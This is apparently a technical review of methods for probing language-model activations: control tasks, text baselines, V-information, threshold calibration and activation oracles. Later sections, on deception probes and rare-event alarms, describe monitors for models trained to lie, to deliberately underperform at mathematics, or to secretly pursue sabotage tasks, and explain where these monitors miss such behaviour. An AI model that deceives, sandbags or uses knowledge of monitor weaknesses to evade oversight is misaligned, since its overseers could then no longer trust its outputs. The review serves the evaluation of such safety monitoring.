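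Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity because it is easier to read there. If so, control-task accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe.

### What the prompting experiment leaves of selectivity

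Li and colleagues raised the same concern. They turned each probing task into a prompt for GPT-2 itself and, instead of a separate classifier, trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens placed before the prompt. They compared this method with a linear classifier and a small neural network.

| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
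|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Neural network | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

Prompting learns the least on its own of the three methods, judging by their accuracy with random GPT-2 weights. It barely beats the majority baseline of 12.58%, while the other two methods still tag more than a third of the words correctly. Yet prompting has the worst selectivity, at 19.8 points against 24.4 and 40.8 for the other two.

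The contradiction comes from assuming that only the probe can account for success on random tags. If that were true, replacing the trained model with a random one would have left prompting's control score roughly unchanged, but it fell from 74.48% to 7.66%. Prompting is an extreme case because GPT-2 itself does most of the computation that a separate probe would normally do. The linear classifier lost only 13 points, so for ordinary probes a good part of the control score probably reflects what the classifier can learn from almost any distinguishable inputs.

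Selectivity remains useful as a warning because it shows how much of a score the probe could have obtained by looking up words, given these particular activations. It does not measure the probe's own capacity, and a low value does not show that the property is absent. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for two measures of sentence structure at every stage of a model's training, because word identity is so easy to read from the activations. Selectivity on both measures still rose steadily during training. Researchers should therefore publish the accuracies on both the real task and the control task, since the difference alone does not show which one changed.

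Control tasks also need a shortcut that the probe could take. For some tasks, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning* used test sets that shared no word sequences with the training data, and the control probes did worse on them than predicting the average. Subtracting a negative score then made selectivity higher than the real probe's score. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, argues that control tasks don't apply when the training and test sets share no words.

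For properties of whole sentences or responses, such as deception, Belinkov finds it unclear how to apply the idea, because there is no word-by-word mapping to memorise. The control has to match the shortcut a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run will correct the model's answer. Copying from earlier positions in the chain works more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The real probes' AUC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so the real probes detected more than position.

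Some probes are tested on a different kind of data from their training data. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines directions computed as the difference between the average activations of two contrasting sets of prompts and then applied unchanged to new data. Memorisation is less of a concern for these directions, but the two prompt sets may still differ in a nuisance variable.

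### Activations from an untrained model

Another control keeps the probe and the labels but takes the activations from an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word embeddings, which represent words without context, through such a network. A linear probe on the result reached 96.3% accuracy on part-of-speech tags, only 0.3 points below a probe on ELMo's trained second layer. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, and a probe can still identify words from a random network's activations. But selectivity was much lower for the untrained network (20.6 against 31.4), which suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on word identity.

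Untrained baselines differ in which weights they randomise. Li and colleagues reset every weight, including the embeddings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers above them, which isolates what those layers compute. The paper applies this baseline to an earlier finding that linear probes can recover the locations of places from a language model's activations. With randomised layers, the probes still explained about 38% of the variation in location at the last layer (R² ≈ 0.38). The trained model's result was about 25 standard deviations above the average of 100 randomised versions. The finding therefore holds, but comparing the result with random guessing would have attributed geographic information to the layers that was already in the embeddings.

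*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline by training the embeddings on the probing task while the layers stay random. None of these baselines rules out a nuisance variable, because training the language model can also make a text's format or topic easier for a probe to decode.

### A classifier trained on the text alone

For that, researchers train a classifier on the words and give it no activations. The usual choice is TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives less weight to words that occur in most texts. (Text baselines for oracles raise further problems, because an oracle can reconstruct the text.)

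The results vary widely between properties. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), classifiers that used only single words and word pairs identified malicious prompts with an accuracy of 0.84 to 1.00, competitive with the activation probes. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), TF-IDF reached an AUC between 0.84 and 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.08 below the probes. However, under equal variances, the same difference in AUC corresponds to a larger difference in d′ when AUC is near 1 than when it is near 0.5. Raising AUC from 0.97 to 0.98, for example, raises d′ from 2.66 to 2.90.

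Other probes more clearly outperform classifiers based on word statistics. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that the best of several such classifiers did significantly worse than its probe. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives an AUC of 0.97 for a probe and 0.83 for TF-IDF, which cannot detect that "not bad" is praise. The same paper shows that training a baseline on too few labels can exaggerate a probe's advantage. Its TF-IDF classifier for toxicity scored 0.836 with 500 training labels and 0.904 with about 5,000.

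Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, applied text baselines more systematically. He asked small language models 784 factual questions and probed the activation at the last token of each question, before the model began to answer. He compared each probe with the strongest of four baselines, which used the question's words, simple numerical features, its subject area, and in one case a label for how hard he expected the question to be.

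A probe on Qwen3-1.7B could tell with 98.2% accuracy whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended. Text features alone reached 95.2%, since nearly all such questions name a year. The activations improved predictions of whether the answer would be correct by at most 3 points, which is within the variation between test folds. They improved predictions of whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer by 7.4 points on Qwen and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B, but by only 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B, again within the noise. Kazei warns that the probe's figure is the best of 29 layers while the baseline's is the best of four, so a margin of a point or two can come from selection alone. The refusal gains for Qwen and Gemma are too large for selection alone to explain. Activations helped more with predicting correctness on another set of questions, PopQA, where Llama's added about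 25 points.

The activations in Kazei's experiment are computed entirely from the question, so a powerful enough text classifier could in principle match any probe. Comparing a probe with a text baseline therefore only shows whether shallow features of the text are sufficient.

### Predictive information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) make this limit precise in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. In Shannon's theory, an encrypted message contains as much information about its subject as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A reader with realistic computing power can use that information only after it has been decrypted. A language model's layers may likewise make a property readable to a linear probe that could never have extracted it from the raw text.

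Predictive information, or V-information, measures what a chosen family of probes V can use. Each probe outputs a probability for every label, and its loss on a case is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true label. Let H(Y | blank) be the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can achieve without seeing an activation, and H(Y | activation) the lowest with it. Then

V-information = H(Y | blank) − H(Y | activation)

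V-information is measured in bits. Xu and colleagues require every family to include probes whose output doesn't depend on the input, such as a linear probe with zero weights and only an intercept. This requirement guarantees that V-information is never negative. V-information is zero if the activations are independent of the label.

In the earlier example, 10 of the 100 rollouts are deceptive. A probe given a blank input does best by assigning every rollout a 10% probability of deception, for an average loss of 0.469 bits. This is the decoder's prior, the part of its performance that doesn't depend on the activations.

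| Probe | Probability of deception it assigns | Average loss | Gain over blank input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10% for every rollout | 0.469 bits | 0 |
| Informative | 31% if flagged, 3% if not | 0.364 bits | 0.105 bits |
| Overconfident constant | 1% for every rollout | 0.677 bits | −0.208 bits |

The earlier probe, whose flags were correct 31% of the time, is the informative one. It had lower accuracy than a readout that always answers "honest", but it ranks higher once the prior is subtracted.

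The last row shows that an estimate can be negative, although the true quantity cannot, when the trained probe is not the best in its family. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) trained probes to predict the correct answer to multiple-choice questions about images. In three of five model variants, the probes had a worse loss than the label frequencies alone, and the paper set the information for those variants to zero.

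Unlike d′, V-information depends on the base rate. If half the rollouts were deceptive, the same 80% hit rate and 20% false-alarm rate would give 0.278 bits, and d′ would still be 1.68.

A more demanding comparison replaces the blank input with an informative baseline, such as word identity. Suppose word identity settles the part of speech of 90 words in 100, and an activation contains the answer only for the other 10. A probe on the activation alone would score lower than one on word identity, so subtracting the word-identity score from the activation score would give a negative result, even though the activation supplies exactly the answers that word identity lacks. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore train one probe on the baseline and the activation together, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activation. The difference between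 the two probes' scores estimates what the activation adds to the baseline.

With simple subtraction, ELMo's first layer appeared to hold 0.04 bits more information about coarse parts of speech than its second, but the gap was 0.02 bits after conditioning on the word embeddings. The same reasoning applies to text baselines. On short chat messages, Laubrock found a median d′ of 1.35 for probes that separated human from AI authors and 1.73 for word frequencies. This shows that the words are sufficient for the task, but a joint classifier is needed to test whether the activations add anything to them.

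### Excess separability

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, combined several of these controls to look for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include test questions. A probe is trained to separate suspect questions from reference questions that were not in the model's training data. If the two sets also differ as texts, the probe will detect that difference whether or not the model has memorised anything.

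Braun's nuisance classifier uses the average word embedding, short character sequences, surface features such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities that an unrelated language model assigns to the text. Excess separability at a layer is the probe's balanced accuracy minus the nuisance classifier's. Further checks use random labels, random directions in the activations, a comparison of two halves of the reference set, and matching for length.

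The obvious test looks for a large excess at any layer. In simulations without contamination, it failed badly, and its error rate depended on how many features the nuisance classifier had.

| Nuisance features | Nuisance classifier's accuracy | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.652 | 3% |
| 400 | 0.609 | 53% |
| 1,200 | 0.570 | 99% |

A classifier with more features needs more data to find the useful ones. With the amount of data fixed, adding features weakened the control and increased the probe's advantage. The same effect could inflate a probe's margin over any text classifier with many word features and few training examples. This includes Kazei's margin for refusals on Qwen, where the strongest baseline was TF-IDF trained on fewer than 549 questions.

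To address this, Braun tests how the probe's accuracy changes across layers instead of how high it is. He gives the layers weights that sum to zero, which cancels the nuisance classifier's score because that score is the same at every layer. But surface features can also become easier or harder to read with depth, so he splits the reference questions into two groups that differ on the surface, measures how well a probe separates them at each layer, and subtracts those scores. To judge significance, he shuffles the labels and refits the probe many times.

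On a widely used set of Wikipedia texts, split by date, the nuisance classifier reached 0.86, so the protocol gave no verdict. Braun ran a fairer test on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on a random half of a benchmark. There the nuisance classifier was close to chance, and one of four comparisons looked significant (p = 0.0075). But the subtracted profile was an estimate, and it varied more than the shuffled results did. When Braun included that variation, p rose to 0.0745. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation because the apparent detection came from the model trained on 7 copies of each question, not the one trained on 50.

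### Why selectivity and d′ answer different questions

d′ measures how well a probe separates two groups of cases, while selectivity measures how much better it does on real labels than on random ones. The large nonlinear probe on ELMo separated real tags almost perfectly but had little selectivity. A probe that detects a nuisance variable can do well on both measures, because the nuisance really does differ between the groups and is unrelated to the random labels.

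Laubrock's newspaper probes, for example, separated human from AI articles with a median d′ of 2.66 on held-out texts, while probes with shuffled labels performed at chance. When he applied the newspaper probes unchanged to the chat messages, the median d′ was −0.46 for the Gemma models and −0.48 for Qwen3. Features that marked AI writing in the newspaper corpus were slightly more typical of human writing in the chats, so the probes were not detecting a general sign of authorship.

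Held-out data from the same source cannot reveal this, because it contains the same nuisance. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) therefore recommends that anyone who claims to measure a concept name the plausible nuisances and test for each. On the three datasets where this was a problem, selecting probes with the help of nuisance labels, instead of by accuracy alone, produced choices that were less sensitive to the nuisance. Decodability fell by at most 0.012 on average.

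Researchers can also remove the correlation from the training data. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes meant to detect that a model is being tested. Probes trained to distinguish benchmark questions from casual requests reach nearly 100% accuracy through format alone. The researchers added test questions in a casual style and ordinary requests in a benchmark style, so that format no longer predicted the label.

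## Setting a probe's threshold when the base rate changes

Researchers often train probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but the mix is rarely that even in deployment. If one conversation in twenty is deceptive, a threshold that suited the training set will produce far more false alarms than hits. Part of this mismatch can be predicted from the training and deployment base rates alone, because a probe trained by logistic regression has the training base rate built into its intercept.

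### The prior in the intercept

Logistic regression converts the probe's score, w·x + b, into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−score). The score is therefore an estimate of the log odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), that the property is present. Bayes' rule splits these log odds into two terms:

log odds given x = ln(density of x when present / density of x when absent) + ln(p/(1 − p))

The first term is the evidence from the activation x, and the second is the prior. The prior is the same for every x, so the fitted probe can only put it in the intercept b. The intercept also contains a constant from the evidence term, so nobody can read the base rate off b directly, but we can still work out how much b should change. If the base rate moves from p to p′ and the activations within each group keep the same distribution, the change is

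ln(p′/(1 − p′)) − ln(p/(1 − p))

For a probe trained on a 50/50 set and used where 5% of cases are positive, the intercept changes by ln(0.05/0.95) − ln(0.5/0.5), or about −2.94. A case that the probe originally gave a probability of 50% now gets 5%, one at 90% gets 32%, and one at 99% gets 84%. Keeping the original intercept and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 gives the same classifications.

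Under the equal-variance model, accuracy is highest with the threshold at c = ln((1 − p)/p)/d′, where p is the base rate. At a base rate of 5%, a probe with d′ = 2 and c = 0 has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. Its accuracy is 84%, well below the 95% that a constant "no" would get. Moving c to 1.47, as the formula gives, raises accuracy to 96% but lowers the hit rate to 32%. This is worthwhile only if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. For someone who considers a miss 19 times as bad, the best threshold is still c = 0, because the adjustments for the base rate and for the greater harm of a miss are both ln(19)/d′ in size and cancel.

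The class ratio in the training data isn't always the right p. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam probes on a few spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones. With 10 spam emails, the raw log odds are −5.2. But their linear probes used a weighted loss in which both classes count equally, so the intercept corresponds to a 50/50 set, and subtracting −5.2 from it would be a serious mistake. For their best probes, the extra negatives raised the AUC by 0.045 on average when there were at most 10 positives. This gain must come from better probe weights, since changing the intercept cannot change the AUC.

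Some probes have no fitted intercept. A mass-mean probe, for example, projects activations onto the difference between the two class averages, and the researcher picks a threshold separately. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared a mass-mean probe with a logistic probe on deliberately wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The AUCs were almost the same, at 0.62 and 0.64, but at the default threshold the mass-mean probe detected none of the lies and the logistic probe detected 96%.

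The shift of −2.94 also assumes that the scores are accurate log odds. A probe with thousands of weights can separate a few hundred training examples perfectly, and its scores are then usually too extreme. If they are twice as large as they should be, the right shift on the probe's own scale is −5.9. Platt scaling deals with this by fitting a new slope and intercept to scores from labelled, held-out cases.

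### A ranking that transferred and a threshold that did not

In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) studied models that answer questions about a video while it is still playing. Their probe predicts whether the frames shown so far contain the evidence needed for the answer ("ready"). They trained it on 3,059 sixteen-second windows from one benchmark, 68.8% of which were ready. It had an AUC of 0.78 on held-out videos. They then applied it unchanged to 3,913 windows from another benchmark, OVO-Bench, where only 13.1% were ready.

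The transferred probe still ranked the windows fairly well, with an AUC of 0.748, compared with 0.832 for a probe trained on OVO-Bench itself. But it classified 99.28% of the windows as ready, and its accuracy was 13.8%. These two figures imply a hit rate of practically 100% and a false-alarm rate of 99.2%.

The base rate cannot be the whole explanation. Under equal variances, a probe with the original AUC and the best threshold for the original data would have a hit rate of about 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.56. At those rates, it would have classified about 61% of the OVO-Bench windows as ready. The scores must therefore have risen for both ready and unready windows. Correcting for the base rate alone would shift the scores by −2.69 in log-odds, which would lower a window with the average score of 0.94 only to about 0.51 and leave far too many windows above the threshold.

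Ben-Ami and colleagues drew eight labelled videos from OVO-Bench at random, refitted only the threshold, and tested it on the remaining videos. Over 200 repetitions, accuracy averaged 86.5%, against 86.8% for the best possible threshold. They ran twelve such tests. In seven, between 13% and 29% of the windows were ready and the AUC was between 0.65 and 0.76. In these seven, the original threshold was on average 23 percentage points less accurate than the best one, and refitting on eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of that gap. In the other five, half the windows were ready, the original threshold was within one percentage point of the best, and refitting lowered accuracy.

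Ben-Ami and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery is less impressive than it sounds. In all seven tests, the best threshold was at most 2.8 points more accurate than a constant answer, and on OVO-Bench, always answering "not ready" gives 86.9%, slightly more than the best threshold. Assuming equal variances, with an AUC of 0.748, the threshold that maximises accuracy would detect only about 6% of the ready windows. When they chose the threshold to maximise H − F instead, accuracy was 69.6%, which is about what an unbiased threshold can achieve at this AUC.

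With the eight videos, the probe no longer classified every window as ready. To use the probe's ranking, the researchers kept the model's answer from the highest-scoring window, which requires no threshold. On a benchmark of short clips, this gave 67.6% correct answers, compared with 60.6% when they chose the window by the model's own confidence.

A mostly positive test set would have hidden the problem. In one such case, the same fault lowered accuracy only from 0.727 to 0.674.

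### When the ranking itself is lost

Adding a constant to every score leaves the AUC unchanged, so comparing the AUC before and after a move to new data shows whether a new threshold can help. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text, on violations of written regulations. Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.908 but an F1 score of only 0.158 at its built-in threshold. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.) Resetting the threshold with ten labelled pairs raised its F1 to 0.804. Llama Guard 3's F1 rose from 0.265 to 0.580, which is still below the 0.67 that flagging everything would score if the test data contain equal numbers of violations and compliant cases, as they seem to.

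Sadhu and colleagues also built their own probe and found that a fixed threshold did not transfer between domains, with false-alarm rates of 77% to 94% at a hit rate of 95%. They recommend recalibrating the threshold for each domain. However, the probe's average AUC on unseen datasets was 0.728, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 78% at that hit rate, assuming equal variances. Recalibration can do little about this because it doesn't change how the probe ranks examples.

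The loss can be much larger than this. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five probes had AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test, but 0.701 to 0.860 on a set of matched cases. Their sensitivity (d′) fell from around 4 to between 0.7 and 1.5.

A probe's ranking of lies above honest answers can reverse on a new test set. In one of the test sets used by Moustafa and colleagues, models falsely deny knowing how to carry out a hazardous task. A logistic probe trained on ordinary lies had an AUC of 0.13 there, or a d′ of about −1.6. Flipping the sign of the score would raise the AUC to 0.87, but would lower it from 0.84 to 0.16 on lies told in a persuasion game, so no single threshold or sign works for both. The activations contained the information needed to detect the false denials, because a probe trained on part of the hazardous-task set reached an AUC of 0.95 on the rest.

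The system prompt used in training seems to matter most for a deception probe's performance. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and attributed 70.6% of the variance in performance to the choice of prompt, far more than to the training data or the layer. On one dataset, switching to a probe trained with a better-matched prompt raised the AUC from 0.374 to 0.697.

AUC may also understate losses at strict thresholds. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moved probes for harmful content from one language model to another. On one dataset, recall at a 10% false-alarm rate fell from 82.0% to 55.4%, and calibration on other models raised it only to 63.5%.

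### Deception probes

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes on activations from models prompted to be honest or deceptive, and reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code.

The method scores each response by averaging its token scores. To allow 1% false alarms, the threshold should be the 99th percentile of these averages on harmless responses, but the code used the 99th percentile of the individual token scores. Correcting the threshold lowered recall on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. The scores had not changed, so the original threshold must have been lower and its false-alarm rate above 1%. On an equal-variance curve through the corrected point, a hit rate of 96% would come with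 about 12% false alarms.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute then tested lie detectors on models they had trained to conceal a behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly at mathematics. They kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed it knew the truth. The table gives medians for the Apollo probe and for their own "Did-You-Lie" probe, which reads the activation where the model answers whether it has just lied.

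| Probe | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained liars | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

On the trained liars, both probes have an AUC of 0.75, but only the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy is near chance, at 0.52. Assuming equal variances, the best threshold at that AUC would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. Worse ranking would therefore explain the Apollo probe's fall from 0.85 to 0.68, and a badly placed threshold would explain the further fall to 0.52. At the same AUC, a threshold set for 1% false alarms would detect fewer than one lie in ten and give a balanced accuracy of about 0.54.

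Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, reported near-chance balanced accuracy for existing detectors in many settings. Such a score doesn't show whether the detectors ranked responses poorly or the threshold was badly set. The labels are also a problem, because when Cooney and colleagues had another model check one part of the benchmark, it disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies.

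More recent probes do much better. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) trained larger probes, which combine several layers and in some cases many tokens, on about 163,000 transcripts. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model should know is false. The best AUCs for detecting AI agents secretly pursuing a second task were 0.987 and 0.980 in two test environments. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the secret task began than a language model that read the transcript. They also tested the probes on eight models trained to lie, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of these models and lowest, at 0.63, for the one that underperforms at mathematics.

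Hollinsworth and colleagues' scoring method may help with threshold transfer. After each step they append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", score the activations once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No", and subtract one score from the other. This cancels any amount the context adds to both scores, which should remove the kind of general rise that ruined the video probe's threshold. However, they set the thresholds for sabotage on the test data itself, so the recall figures do not show whether a threshold chosen in advance would hold. They also say false positives could be an obstacle to real deployments.

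### Alarms about rare events

Suppose a probe has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, and one case in 1,000 is positive. Among 100,000 cases, 100 are positive and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 negatives. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are true, or about 9%. In general,

precision = pH/(pH + (1 − p)F)

For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. If a probe raises no false alarms in n independent negative cases, the upper end of the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate is about 3/n, so confirming a rate of 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 negative cases with no false alarms. A precision of 9% can still be useful if a person or a monitor that uses more compute checks the alarms, since checking 1,094 cases instead of 100,000 finds 95 of the 100 positives.

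The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per turn or per trajectory. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* detected all 37 falsifying trajectories at a threshold that flagged 5% of neutral turns. The agents took 16 turns on average. If false alarms were independent across turns, 56% of entirely honest 16-turn trajectories would contain at least one. At a per-turn rate of 1%, 15% would. Errors within a trajectory probably cluster, which would make these figures too high, but a per-turn rate still understates how often an honest trajectory gets flagged.

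All of this assumes that the false-alarm rate measured in testing still applies. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that it may not apply if a developer sets the threshold on curated harmless prompts and real users write differently. In the example above, an increase in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% would cut precision from 9% to under 5%.

### Estimating how common the property is

Researchers sometimes run a readout over many unlabelled cases and report how often it gives a positive reading. That rate, q, mixes hits and false alarms:

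q = pH + (1 − p)F

Solving for the base rate gives

p = (q − F)/(H − F)

If a readout with H = 0.80 and F = 0.40 answers "yes" in 50% of cases, the estimated prevalence is (0.50 − 0.40)/(0.80 − 0.40), or 25%. In 100 cases with 25 positives, the readout would flag 20 of the positives and 30 of the 75 negatives, which gives the observed 50. Treating the "yes" rate as the prevalence would therefore overstate it by a factor of two. The estimate can also supply the new base rate for the intercept correction when the new data are unlabelled.

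The formula divides by H − F, so it magnifies every error when the readout is weak and that difference is small. If H and F come from 50 labelled cases each and q from 1,000 readings, an approximate 95% interval for the prevalence in this example runs from zero to about 52%. The formula gives practically arbitrary answers for an oracle like the one that Jakkli and colleagues tested for missing information, whose H and F were nearly equal.

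The correction also fails if H or F has changed since testing, and the error is much worse for rare properties. With a true prevalence of 0.1%, a hit rate of 0.95 and an assumed false-alarm rate of 1%, an actual false-alarm rate of 2% produces an estimate of 1.2%, about twelve times too high. If the actual rate is 0.5%, the estimate is negative. A result below 0 or above 1 is a clear sign that something is wrong. For example, the formula gives a prevalence of about 128% for the video probe on OVO-Bench, using the rates of 0.90 and 0.56 inferred for its original data. An error that leaves the result between 0 and 1 can't be detected this way, so it is safer to label a random sample of the new cases and measure both rates again.

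Even then, a probe may not have a single hit rate for all lies. The logistic probe that Moustafa and colleagues tested detected 99% of the lies in the persuasion game and practically none of the false denials of hazardous knowledge. If the mix of lies in deployment differs from the mix in the labelled sample, the overall hit rate changes too, even though the probe, its threshold and its hit rate on each kind of lie stay the same.

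## Measuring and removing an oracle's default answer

A trained probe has one intercept, and if it is misplaced, correcting it once fixes it for all later readings. An activation oracle's default answer depends on the question as well as the oracle's weights, so it can change with each new question. Oracles from the same Qwen family leaned towards "yes" when Jakkli and colleagues asked about missing information and towards "No" when Bauer and colleagues asked about sycophancy.

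Sometimes the wording of the question causes the default answer. In an experiment on why a model revises its reasoning, Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle whether the model was missing any information and added "If no, say not sure", which left the oracle no way to give a plain "no".

### Five checks for each question

For a yes-or-no question, we can treat the logit margin as a sum of three parts:

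margin = x − t + w

Here x is the evidence in the activations, t is the amount of evidence required for a "Yes" to the question, and w is the oracle's bias toward the word "Yes" over "No". A question about blatant sycophancy has a higher t than one about slight sycophancy. When the activations contain no relevant evidence, only w − t is left, and its sign determines the default answer. The sum is an approximation because its terms may interact in a real oracle, but it shows what each of the following checks can isolate.

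1. Ask the same question about activations from unrelated text. This neutral baseline shows the default answer directly.
2. Ask the question in reverse, so that "No" means the property is present. The margin is then −(x − t) + w. Half the difference between the original margin and the reversed one is x − t, which no longer contains the word preference. Half their sum is w.
3. If the question lists its options, ask it again with the options swapped, because an oracle may favor whichever option comes first or last.
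4. Run a positive control for each wording, on activations that should make the answer easy, such as those from tokens where the target model has just written it. Include cases with both answers, since an oracle can pass a one-sided control with its default.
5. Record the margin along with the answer.

The margin has to be computed from the oracle's logits. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) found that scores computed from the logits give a useful signal, but the numerical confidence an oracle writes down when asked does not.

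Subtracting the average neutral margin from every reading can overcorrect for an oracle's default answer. Suppose the invented oracle, whose margins were around −4 for deceptive rollouts and −6 for honest ones, has margins around −7 for recipes and computer code. Subtraction moves the two groups of rollouts to about +3 and +1, so an oracle that always answered "No" now nearly always answers "Yes". The honest rollouts end up above zero because they resemble deceptive ones more than recipes do. Neutral activations show which answer an oracle favours, but setting a good threshold requires labelled examples of the two states the oracle has to distinguish.

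### The car-wash study

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Heejin Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. Only driving gets the car there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 rollouts, recommended driving in 10, and gave no clear recommendation in the other six. Jo then tested whether an oracle could detect the wrong answer before the model wrote it.

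The test used 22 rollouts, of which 16 ended in "walk" and six in "drive". Jo recorded activations at six places in each, from the start of the model's turn to the word that commits it to an answer, and asked the oracle "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" Just before the committing word, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of the 22 rollouts. An oracle with a strong default of "walk" could have given that many "walk" answers whatever the input.

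For the neutral baseline, Jo asked the same question about 24 readings from eight unrelated prompts on philosophy, arithmetic, recipes and code. One answer named both options. Of the other 23, 19 were "drive" and four were "walk". Jo had decided beforehand that a "walk" share of 40% to 60% would support a genuine signal and that 70% or more would indicate a bias towards "walk". The share was 17%, outside both ranges, because the oracle favoured "drive".

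Two comparisons are possible with these counts. In the table, "walk" plays the part of "yes", and the rates include the log-linear correction.

| Comparison | "Walk" in the first group | "Walk" in the second group | d′ | 95% interval for d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-wash rollouts against unrelated text | 15 of 22 | 4 of 23 | 1.34 | 0.5 to 2.1 |
| Rollouts ending in "walk" against rollouts ending in "drive" | 10 of 16 | 5 of 6 | −0.49 | −1.8 to 0.8 |

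The comparison with unrelated text shows that something in the car-wash activations moves the oracle away from "drive", so the "walk" answers don't come from its default. The interval is a little too narrow because the 23 neutral readings came from only eight prompts. If readings from the same prompt always agreed, the interval would run from about 0.2 to 2.5, which still excludes zero.

But recipes and code differ from a car-wash conversation in many ways besides the answer the target model is about to give. A d′ of 1.34 measures how well the oracle's answers separate conversations about a car wash from texts about something else. An oracle that detected only the short distance might answer "walk" because people usually walk 100 meters, whatever the target model was about to recommend. Jo also checked for text inversion and found it unlikely that the oracle was merely repeating nearby words,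 but an oracle could infer "walk" from the distance without repeating anything. A more closely matched baseline would use texts that mention cars, walking and short distances without posing the question.

To test whether the oracle detects which answer is coming, we compare its answers across the two kinds of rollout. Here it answered "walk" more often before "drive" than before "walk", but the difference could easily be chance (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.62). With only six "drive" rollouts, the interval for d′ is wide enough to include both a clearly reversed signal and a value of 0.8, at which a readout could classify about two thirds of cases correctly. The study therefore provides no evidence that the oracle can predict the answer, but doesn't rule it out.

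Jo instead suggests that the target model leans towards "walk" in every rollout, and that extended reasoning overrides this lean late in a few of them. Consistent with this, nine of the ten "drive" answers in the full set of rollouts came after the model had reasoned at length. If Jo is right, the comparison between rollouts uses the wrong labels, because all 22 were in the same state when the oracle examined them. The −0.49 would then not measure how accurately the oracle reads that state.

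The timing is a difficulty because these readings come from immediately before the committing word. The override must have happened at the last moment or left little trace at the one layer Jo used.

The oracle may be barely able to tell the two answers apart even when it receives the answer's own tokens. In the positive control, where the activations included the committing word and the tokens after it, the oracle answered "walk" for 11 of the 16 "walk" rollouts and "drive" for three of the six "drive" rollouts. Jo sets those three aside as uninformative because "drive" is the default, but combined with the "walk" group they help estimate sensitivity. If the other three answers were "walk", d′ is about 0.46, with an interval from −0.7 to 1.6. The added tokens also made little difference in the "walk" group, where the oracle answered "walk" for 12 of the 16 rollouts three quarters of the way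 to the committing word, 10 just before it and 11 at it.

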